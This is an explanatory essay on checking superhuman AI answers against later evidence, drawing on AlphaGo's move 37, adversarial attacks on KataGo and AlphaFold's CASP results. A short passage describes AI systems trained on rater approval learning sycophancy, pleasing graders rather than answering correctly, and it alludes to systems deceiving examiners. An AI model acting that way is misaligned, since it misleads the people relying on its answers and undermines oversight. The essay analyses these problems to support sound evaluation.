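# Delayed ground truth: when later events can confirm AI answers that people cannot judge

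## How reality can confirm an answer that people cannot judge

*Ground truth* is the fact that settles whether an answer was right, regardless of anyone's opinion. If people guess how many coins a jar holds, the count is the ground truth. Artificial intelligence developers have often used the judgment of human experts instead, having them label images, mark translations and grade code. This works only if the experts know better than the machine. When a system becomes better at a task than any person, its makers have to check its answers against other evidence, such as the result of a game or a laboratory measurement. Such evidence often comes long after someone has acted on the answer, and for some kinds of advice it never comes.

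*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess to illustrate the difficulty. Anyone who knows the rules can see whether a chess program wins, but it is harder to judge whether its twentieth move was good, because the program plays far better than the person checking it. A move that seems strange to a grandmaster may be a deep idea or a blunder, and the two can look the same from the board alone. Go professionals were in this position in 2016, when the program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol.

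### What an expert's agreement is worth

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), offers a way to put a number on agreement. Let H be the claim that an answer is right, and X(H) the event that expert X believes it. The weight of X's belief as evidence is the ratio

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H),

that is, how much likelier the expert is to accept the answer if it is right than if it is wrong. Suppose an expert accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The ratio is 9, and someone who began at even odds should end up 90% confident. Now suppose the answers lie beyond the expert's understanding, so that she accepts 40% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The ratio is 1. Her approval leaves the odds exactly where they were, and so does her disapproval.

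Asking more experts may not help much. Agreement from a second expert, Y, multiplies the ratio by P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H), and this factor is also 1 if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman's example is a guru with obedient followers. Experts who learned from the same textbooks are more independent than such followers, but they may well all make the same mistake about an idea that isn't in any of those textbooks.

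*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) develops a formal theory of this limit, in which the distinctions an evaluator can draw limit what it can certify. Getting finer judgements from the evaluator can raise the limit, but testing the system harder does not. For the most advanced systems, there may be no single evaluator that can draw fine enough distinctions.

Experts can still help here, mainly by finding errors. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's rare illness but certain that it is not heart failure. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements, called complementary labels, to estimate a system's accuracy without the right answers. In the simplest case, each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the system answers wrongly, it will have chosen the ruled-out option about one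 time in three. If it chooses that option on 10% of all questions, it is therefore wrong on about 30% of them. The method estimates the error rate but does not identify most of the individual wrong answers.

Fluri and colleagues instead look for contradictions in a program's answers. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so a program should rate every version the same. The researchers tested this on 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of superhuman strength that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions, and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered that to 0% once Black had played it. An amateur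 can see that at least one of the two figures must be wrong, without knowing which. But a program can also be consistent and still be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) suggests that as the gap between people and machines grows, AI assistance may have to generate evidence, tests or checkable subtasks so that people can assess answers they could not have produced.

### Delay, counterfactuals and two ways of evaluating

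*Confirmation delay* is the time between acting on an answer and learning whether it was right. A gardener who plants tulip bulbs in October finds out in April whether they were healthy.

A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened had someone made a different choice. A driver who takes the motorway never learns how long the coast road would have taken that morning. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the problem its standard form. Take a pupil u who could spend a year on a new arithmetic programme, t, or on the usual one, c. Write Y_t(u) for the test score the pupil would get after the first and Y_c(u) for the score after the second. The effect of the new programme on this pupil is the difference

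Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Because the pupil can live through the year only once, nobody can observe both scores, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. It applies even when people feel sure of the answer. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on believes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, but they would be much less sure if the lamp had been flickering on its own all evening.

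Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume stability, for instance that a piece of equipment behaves the same today as it did yesterday. Or a researcher can give the treatment t to some pupils and the control c to others, then compare the averages, T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c). The second method estimates the average effect over many pupils, but not the effect on any particular pupil. Both methods rely on assumptions that nobody can test directly.

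Some answers do not have this difficulty. A claim about the shape of a molecule is true or false by itself, with no alternative to compare. But advice recommends one course of action over another, and only one of them is carried out.

The remaining two terms come from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* *Output-focused evaluation* judges an answer by examining the answer itself. *Process-focused evaluation* judges it by what we know about the system that produced it, such as its record or its training. Carlsmith's example is a textbook on string theory. One reader tries to follow the physics, while another looks into the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. The second reader can have good grounds for trusting the book without understanding the physics, which agrees with Goldman's point that a layperson may have reasons to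 think an expert's reasons are good without sharing those reasons.

In practice people mix the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, and Bob could hardly have invented such a good false one. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have, so the story would be much weaker evidence. Even a careful reading of an AI system's answer therefore depends partly on assumptions about the system.

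### Five questions to ask of any confirmation

1. How long does confirmation take? A forecast about a tournament has to wait for the final. Carlsmith notes that profits may eventually grade a business strategy, but that such results are slow to arrive and there are few of them to learn from.

2. Does it test the single answer, or only the system's average? A won game shows that a chess program played well enough overall, and it may still contain bad moves. Averages can mislead too. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what to make of a chess program that beats a world champion and loses to an amateur. For Burden the purpose of evaluation is to predict how a system will behave outside the test, and a bare success rate does that poorly unless one knows how hard the test items were.

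3. Does anyone ever observe the alternative? A chess program can return to a position and try another move. No company can return to the day before a merger.

4. How often can people repeat the test? Chance dominates short records. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will be right half the time on average, but over ten questions the success rate typically strays from that by about 16 percentage points, over a thousand by less than 2. A system that is right 60% of the time is therefore hard to tell from a coin after ten answers and easy to tell after a thousand.

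5. What does an error cost before anyone finds it? The harm grows with the delay and with the number of decisions that rely on the answer in the meantime. A lender that makes 100 loans a day on a faulty scoring rule, and needs a year to see the defaults, will have made 36,500 loans by then.

### Late, partial and missing confirmation

People often call an answer "not yet verified" when they mean one of three different things. The tasks that Fluri and colleagues chose include an example of each.

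Anyone can check a forecast by waiting until its date and seeing whether the event happened. The practical problems are the delay and the risk that the forecaster will have changed by then. For example, a company may have replaced the model that made the forecast.

The result of a chess game only partly confirms that a particular move was good. The game ends within hours and its result is beyond dispute, but that result also depends on the other moves and the opponent's mistakes. Waiting longer doesn't help, but it does help to replay the position many times with different moves, or to have a stronger player analyse it, if there is one.

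The third example is a bail decision. A judge, or a program advising one, predicts that a suspect will commit another crime, and the suspect goes to jail. The prediction can never be confirmed, because jail removes the opportunity for the crime. This also distorts the record of the whole system, which shows an error when a released suspect reoffends but not when a jailed suspect would have done no harm. A program that jails too many people can therefore look very accurate. Fluri and colleagues add that people may disagree about what the right decision was, for instance over fairness. That is a separate problem, which observing the suspect could not resolve.

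The most harmful of these confusions is probably expecting late confirmation when none will come. It encourages people to act now because they expect later events to correct them, even though the events they will see could follow either a good decision or a bad one.

### When experience produces skill

Psychologists studied a version of this problem in people long before it arose for machines. Daniel Kahneman, known for his experiments on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had spent his career studying what fire commanders and other experienced professionals do well, tried for several years to find out where they disagreed. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they largely agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens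 next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that this sort of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection in an infant before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be in the price. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class, based on Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which highly educated specialists forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

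Plentiful feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. This infected them, so every result seemed to confirm his skill.

Confidence also doesn't show which kind of expert someone is. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the safe way to evaluate a judgement is to look at how predictable the environment is and what opportunity the judge has had to learn it. This is process-focused evaluation, and it can also be applied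 to an AI's judgements.

Machines can extract more from weak cues than people can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts did better in 8. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, because a formula treats the same case the same way every time. So the failure of human experts in a field does not prove that a machine will fail there too. But the formulas needed a reliable, measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and conditions that did not change too fast. A machine can make better use of outcomes than a person can, but it still needs them to learn a skill and to demonstrate it.

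The physician's mistake is the more worrying precedent for current AI systems. Developers can train a system on the approval of human raters, and this feedback is fast, abundant and clear. But on questions the raters cannot judge, it measures what pleases them, so the system learns to please them rather than to answer correctly. Carlsmith lists the result, sycophancy, among the ways evaluation fails, because the system produces content that plays to its graders' biases.

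Kahneman and Klein also warn that real skill can be narrow. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell its products but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced, and neither the analyst nor the client can easily tell where the skill ends. The same doubt arises when an AI system has a long record on tasks that give quick results and someone consults it on a task that doesn't. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful, though, that good performance can carry over to such tasks if the system is not deceiving its examiners.

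## AlphaGo's move 37: what winning a game confirms

A game provides one of the quickest and clearest confirmations. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. After a few hours, one of them has won. DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo, could learn from such results how well the program played, but much less about any single move, including the famous move 37 against Lee Sedol.

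### Game 2

Lee played AlphaGo over five games in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, called him the top Go player of the past decade. AlphaGo won the first game. In the second, on 10 March, it played black, and about an hour in it made a *shoulder hit*, placing a stone diagonally above one of Lee's to press it down towards the edge of the board. Players usually do this from the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it from the fifth, which seemed to offer Lee too much territory along the side.

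A match commentator double-checked his screens for a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. The radio station KVNF (2016) relayed a Korea Herald report that the move made Lee leave his seat, probably to pull himself together. He took about 15 minutes to reply. He was a few points behind when he resigned hours later, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). Motherboard reported that he afterwards called AlphaGo's game near-perfect and said that none of its moves had seemed unreasonable to him.

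Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, told Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player choosing move 37. This figure, which accounts for much of the move's fame, measures how unlikely a human was to play it. People often repeat it as a measure of the move's brilliance, but most moves that no human would play are bad.

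### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. It combined two kinds of neural network with tree search.

The *policy network* takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move the human expert played, and on new positions it was right 57% of the time. Figures like one in ten thousand come from its output. A hopeless move and a superb one that nobody has thought of can both get a very low probability.

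The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, the researchers first improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They then had the improved copy play millions of games against itself and trained the value network to predict the winners.

The *tree search* uses both networks to look ahead. AlphaGo runs many simulations of how the game might continue, and at each step of a simulation it picks the move with the highest total of

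Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the simulations have tried the move, and Q is the average result of those tries. So u is a bonus that steers the search towards plausible moves and shrinks for each move as the search tries it more. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it twice, once with the value network and once by quickly playing the game out to the end with a cruder policy. It uses the combined score to update Q for every move on the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

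A move with a P of one in ten thousand starts with a thousandth of the bonus of a move with a P of one in ten, so the search may reach it late or never. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that move 37 must have had a very high Q to make up for this. The fast policy had also learned from human games, so Bailey credits the high Q to the value network, which had learned from self-play. Since the search involves some chance, she thinks AlphaGo could easily have played something else.

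Before the game ended, the evidence for move 37 itself consisted of AlphaGo's own estimates, which nobody in the room could check. Everyone else had only process-focused evidence, namely that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, all five against Fan Hui and one against Lee. That record was a good reason to think that a strange move by AlphaGo was more likely to be clever than the same move by an unknown amateur, but not that this particular move was better than the alternatives.

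Whether move 37 was a mistake has a definite answer in principle. From any position in Go, one side would win if both played perfectly, and a move is a mistake if it turns a won position into a lost one. Silver and colleagues explain that nobody can work out the answer because a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so the number of possible sequences is about 360 digits long. The result of the game is therefore only a proxy for the ground truth about move 37.

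### What one win is worth

Suppose that a good move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, which would be a useful gain between strong players. If the player then wins, the evidence that the move was good is the ratio

0.53 / 0.50 = 1.06.

Someone who began at even odds should now be about 51.5% confident. A loss would have lowered their confidence by about as little, with a ratio of 0.94.

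To do better, one could go back to the position and play it out many times, half the time with the new move and half the time with the old one. A standard statistical test, set to give a false alarm 5% of the time and to detect a real difference 80% of the time, needs this many games from each branch:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350.

That makes 8,700 games in all. Hassabis expected each match game to last four to five hours, so two people would need four to five years to play them without a break. If the move added only one percentage point to the chance of winning, the experiment would need about 39,000 games from each branch. Programs can play fast enough to make this practical, but the experiment would then measure how well the move works in games between programs, which may differ from how well it works against Lee.

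We can learn much more about the player from the same results. One hypothesis is that AlphaGo was Lee's equal, and another is that it would beat him in 80% of games. One win favours the second by 1.6 to 1, and the final match score of 4–1 favours it by about 2.6 to 1. That evidence is modest, but it builds up over more games. A later version of AlphaGo won 60 games in a row against human opponents, which favours an 80% player over an equal one by more than a trillion to one. None of those games tested move 37, which AlphaGo played once.

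Every new result adds to the record that can confirm a system, but only evidence about a particular answer can confirm that answer.

DeepMind's researchers ran into this problem when they trained the value network. At first they labelled every position in each game with the game's final result. The network memorised the games, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues explain that successive positions differ by just one stone but share the same label, so a long game supplies much less information than its number of positions suggests. The researchers then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones. AlphaGo could learn from wins and losses because it had so many of them, whereas a spectator of game 2 had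 only one result to go on.

That one result also depended on Lee. He spent 15 minutes of his two hours for the game on his reply. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional whose comments Hassabis quotes, thought Lee lost because of later mistakes in overtime. If so, move 37 may have helped AlphaGo partly by using up Lee's time, which a bad but baffling move could also have done. But Shenoute, in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the time, mentions another professional who saw the game differently and was saying around move 150 that Lee had made almost no mistakes.

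### What later analysis found

On the day of the game, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* that the shoulder hit made some of AlphaGo's odd earlier moves work, and that the program ended up with ten points of territory in that area. Hassabis later called the move critical to the win.

Later analysis with stronger programs suggests that move 37 was very good but probably did not decide the game. KataGo, an open-source program much stronger than the best human players, would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). A more recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, so it is a fairly natural move for a modern program. But KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes over that move and the next few. Lee's reply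 was sound, and both players had other options that were about as good.

KataGo evaluates the move more reliably than any commentator could in 2016. How much its favorable evaluation adds depends on whether it would also rate the move highly if the move were bad, which is Goldman's question about a second expert. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo's value network did, and programs trained this way turn out to share at least one serious weakness.

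### Move 78 and move 48

Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March. AlphaGo had a strong position until Lee played an unexpected move in the centre, move 78. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. International Business Times' *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* (2016) quotes messages Hassabis wrote during the game, which place the mistake at move 79 and say that AlphaGo's own assessment did not reflect it until around move 87. AlphaGo then played badly and resigned after move 180.

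Hassabis reportedly said in an interview that AlphaGo had also given move 78, Sedol's wedge in game 4, less than a one in ten thousand chance. In the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude points out that AlphaGo would then have searched the move very little beforehand. The policy network thus gave about the same low probability to the move that made AlphaGo famous and the one that beat it, so that probability was no guide to the quality of either move. Game 4 also shows that the estimates AlphaGo relied on for move 37 could be badly wrong for several moves in a row.

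Professionals called move 78 brilliant, and it worked. On the same day, apetresc (2016) asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* whether it would have worked against the best reply. We can't tell from Lee's win, because AlphaGo didn't play that reply.

AlphaGo won game 5, but the commentator Michael Redmond thought that its move 48 looked like a mistake. Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* also says that AlphaGo had to recover from a big early mistake. After the game, Hassabis wrote that the early move might instead have been a creative and effective new idea. Although his company had the program, its internal estimates and the final result, he still could not say which it was.

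### Programs that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs

Even if a win mainly confirms the player, a long winning record may not confirm the player thoroughly, as the Go program KataGo shows. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. These *adversaries* played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult its network to predict its moves, but in the game itself they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

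The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked that exploit and trained a second adversary. It won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched enough to be far stronger than any human, and 72% when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Training the second adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

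The adversaries were not strong players, but they beat KataGo because it misjudges the safety of certain ring-shaped groups of stones, which amateurs easily learn to handle. Human experts could copy the approach without a computer's help and consistently beat several top programs. KataGo beats professionals, the adversaries beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversaries, so no single ranking of strength can describe these results. Burden's puzzle about chess therefore has a real counterpart in Go.

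Wang and colleagues had chosen Go partly because they thought Go programs would probably be hard to exploit. Every opponent looks for weaknesses, so a program that keeps winning should have few left. But KataGo had trained mostly against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot will never exploit it, however many games they play.

KataGo's developer and the researchers then tried to fix the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

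- KataGo's developer had added positions based on the known attack to the program's training games.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
- They built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the older design was to blame.

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. KataGo with the first defence never lost to the original adversary. But all three defences failed against newly trained adversaries.

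| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

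The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version ran 4,096 simulations per move. But the attackers usually needed much less computing power than the defenders had used, and most of their successful attacks were variations on the original one. The variations look alike to a human, but the programs had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea.

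The vision transformer's failure suggests that the older network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation, but they haven't shown that it is the cause. The attack also works on several Go programs built by other teams, so agreement among such programs about a move is weaker evidence than it appears.

David Wu, who developed KataGo, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. That seems the right way to read a winning record, which shows how a system does against the kinds of opponent it has met. For most purposes in Go that is enough, but the record becomes misleading when somebody is looking for cases where the system fails, or when the system meets an unusual situation by accident.

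### Why most fields have no such record

Go programs, unlike most AI systems, can be tested by having them play one another. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim asks how someone in 1970 might have measured progress in computer chess. Grandmasters could have graded each program's moves, and this would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves that grandmasters approved of were no longer always the ones that won. Ten years later the grades would have been meaningless. Nobody had to rely on them, because chess programs could also play one another. Their games showed that they became far better than the best humans about a decade after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

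In Go, competition replaces the judge's opinion with a result and supplies opponents strong enough to reveal differences that no human could see. Ordinary competition can still miss a serious weakness, as the adversaries that beat KataGo showed. Those adversaries were a different kind of opponent, but they too found the weakness by competing, so nobody could have run the experiment in a field without opponents.

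Manheim argues that most fields are like this, and that people usually test AI systems there by comparing their answers with those of human experts. Once a system is better than the experts, this comparison can count its best answers as errors. For example, if a program detects a cancer on a scan in which no radiologist can see anything, the test marks the answer wrong. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, the program was probably right, but someone has to go back and check, and Manheim doubts that anyone would bother.

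People can measure driving safety by counting accidents, but this too shows only part of what a system can do. A self-driving car has to obey the speed limit, so its accident record cannot show whether it would still be safer than a human at much higher speeds.

A program's treatment recommendations are harder to confirm than its diagnoses. The tumour on the scan would have grown whether or not anyone believed the program. But if a program recommends a medicine that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will probably refuse to prescribe it, and then there will be no result to show whether the program was right.

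## AlphaFold: predictions tested against hidden experimental structures

A laboratory can often measure a protein's shape and compare it with a prediction. This checks a single answer directly, unlike the result of a Go game. In 2020 DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a public test of this kind. The program did so well that biologists now use its predictions for millions of proteins whose shapes no laboratory has measured.

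### From sequence to shape

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living cells. Each one is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, or *residues* once they are in the chain. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains that myoglobin's shape forms a pocket around an iron-containing molecule, which lets the iron pick up and release oxygen.

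Biologists can easily read a protein's sequence of amino acids from its gene, but its shape is much harder to find. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, researchers have to purify the protein, often crystallize it, and then locate its atoms with a method such as X-ray crystallography. This can take years and sometimes fails. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* reports that scientists had found roughly 170,000 structures in 50 years of such work.

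The task is to predict the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence, without doing the experiment. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites an estimate that a chain of 100 residues would need about 10^52 years to find its shape by random search. AlphaFold 2 instead aligns the sequence with related sequences from other organisms to find positions that tend to change together during evolution, because such positions probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network that DeepMind trained on measured structures turns these patterns into coordinates.

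### How CASP keeps the answers hidden

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did poorly in real use. According to Lupas, Pereira and colleagues in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the structures they claimed to predict. To rule this out, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up a test in 1994 called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). It has run every two years since.

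1. Laboratories that have solved a structure, or are about to, tell the organisers before they publish it.
2. The organisers release the sequence, and teams typically have three weeks to send in their predictions.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. They see a number for each team and don't know who is behind it.
4. The organisers publish the results and hold a conference to discuss them.

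A team has to submit its prediction before the structure is public, so it cannot adjust the prediction to match. The assessors see the structure and may add new measures of accuracy, but they cannot choose measures that favour a particular team if they don't know which team made which prediction. CASP (2026) also bars assessors from competing in the parts they assess, and asks for results on the previous round's criteria where possible. A prediction also cannot affect the protein, whereas the physician's unwashed hands affected his patients.

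Almost everyone did badly in the first round. After the second, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". These failures were useful because they showed that earlier claims had been too optimistic.

Confirmation takes months. In 2026, CASP released its first sequences at the end of April, closed the modelling season around the start of September and promised results for the end of November, so teams waited about three to seven months to learn how they had done.

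### The GDT score and the 2020 result

CASP's main measure is the *global distance test*, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and look at one carbon atom in each residue, the alpha carbon. They find the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (Å) of the right place, then within 2, 4 and 8 Å. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart. The score is the average of the four percentages:

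GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

A prediction that places 60% of the atoms within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å has a GDT of 82, the average of those four percentages. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, describe predictions that score around 20 as largely random and those around 50 as having the right overall arrangement. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

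AlphaFold 2's median score in that round, CASP14, was 92.4. On the hardest proteins, those without detectable relatives of known structure, its median was 87. The first version of AlphaFold scored 58.9 on such proteins in 2018, and the best group in 2016 scored about 40.

CASP ranks teams by how many standard deviations their scores lie above the average for all teams. AlphaFold 2 averaged 2.65 and the runner-up 1.00, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. Lupas and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's raw scores were usually above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the best model from any other team scored below 60.

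AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of the roughly 100 targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, which it had not learned to predict. Laboratories had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which Bouatta and colleagues think may be less accurate than X-ray crystallography. Some of the apparent error on those two may therefore come from the measurements, since even a good laboratory can only estimate the ground truth, which is the protein's real shape.

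During the assessment, the results of the anonymous group 427 looked too good. One assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's laboratory could check, because for almost ten years it had held X-ray data on a protein from a microbe without being able to work out the structure. X-ray data show how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays but not the phases of the waves, which researchers also need. They can recover the phases by starting from a structural model, a technique called *molecular replacement*, but this works only if the model closely resembles the protein.

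The laboratory readily solved the structure using the model from group 427, which turned out to be DeepMind. No one could have leaked the structure, because no one knew it when the prediction was made.

The model scored about 80, against about 55 for the next best teams. Of the 20 highest-ranking teams on this protein, 12 submitted essentially the same structure from a public prediction server, so their agreement was little more evidence than a single submission, as with Goldman's guru and his followers.

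### A confidence score for predictions nobody has tested

The public AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predictions, over a thousand times the number of those measured structures (170,000). CASP can show that AlphaFold is usually accurate, but a biologist wants to know whether its prediction is accurate for one protein, and often for one part of that protein.

AlphaFold therefore gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The actual test requires a measured structure. It takes the distances between a residue's atoms and other atoms nearby, and finds the share that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The average of the four shares is the residue's true score. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains that part of the network learned during training to estimate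 this score, and that it also does so for proteins whose structures nobody has measured. Users treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low.

The score can be trusted only if it is calibrated, meaning that residues with a pLDDT of about 90 have a true score of about 90 on average. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, using 10,215 protein chains (2.76 million residues) that AlphaFold had not trained on. The pLDDT was too high about as often as it was too low, and its correlation with the true score was about 0.76. That accounts for a little over half of the variation in accuracy, so the score is informative but can still be wrong about a single residue.

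The developers ran this check themselves, on structures that were already public, so it gave less protection against wishful thinking than CASP did, but it was about a hundred times as large. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that the accuracy seen at CASP14 carried over to a large sample of structures deposited after the training data cutoff.

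A biologist who extends this trust to an untested protein has to assume that a score of 90 is as reliable there as it was on the tested ones. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary proteins, but nobody can check it across the whole database because laboratories mostly measure proteins that interest them and that their methods can handle. The untested proteins certainly include more difficult cases. Only 36% of residues in human proteins have a pLDDT above 90. The lower scores do no harm by themselves, because users can see them, but a score of 90 might be less reliable on unusual proteins than on familiar ones.

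A biologist might design an experiment around a high-confidence region of a protein and ignore a low-confidence stretch that connects it to the next region. Low scores can also be useful, because many of these stretches probably have no fixed shape to predict.

A system can predict protein structures well without being able to tell which of its predictions are good. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose coding agents to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could use sequence and structure databases, but they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. Without a reliable confidence score, someone would have to determine each protein's structure experimentally to know which answers to use.

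### Confident predictions compared with X-ray data

An X-ray experiment produces a *density map*, which shows where the electrons are in a crystal. Researchers build a model of the atoms to fit the map and deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Some scientists had argued that when AlphaFold's prediction differed from a deposited model, the prediction might be correct, since parts of many maps are unclear and the researchers may have misread them.

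Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold predictions with X-ray data. They started with 215 structures that laboratories had deposited over six months and used the 102 with the best maps for most of the analysis. They computed the maps with help from AlphaFold predictions but without the deposited models, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The deposited models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, against 0.56 for the AlphaFold predictions.

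The researchers also measured how far AlphaFold's alpha carbons were from their positions in the deposited models. For comparison, they used pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| | Median difference | Share of atoms more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
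| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's higher-confidence predictions are clearly more accurate. But one in ten of the positions predicted with the most confidence was off by more than the length of a chemical bond, twice as often as two measurements of the same protein differ by that much. Most errors were small and a few were very large, so the median error is a poor guide to the worst ones.

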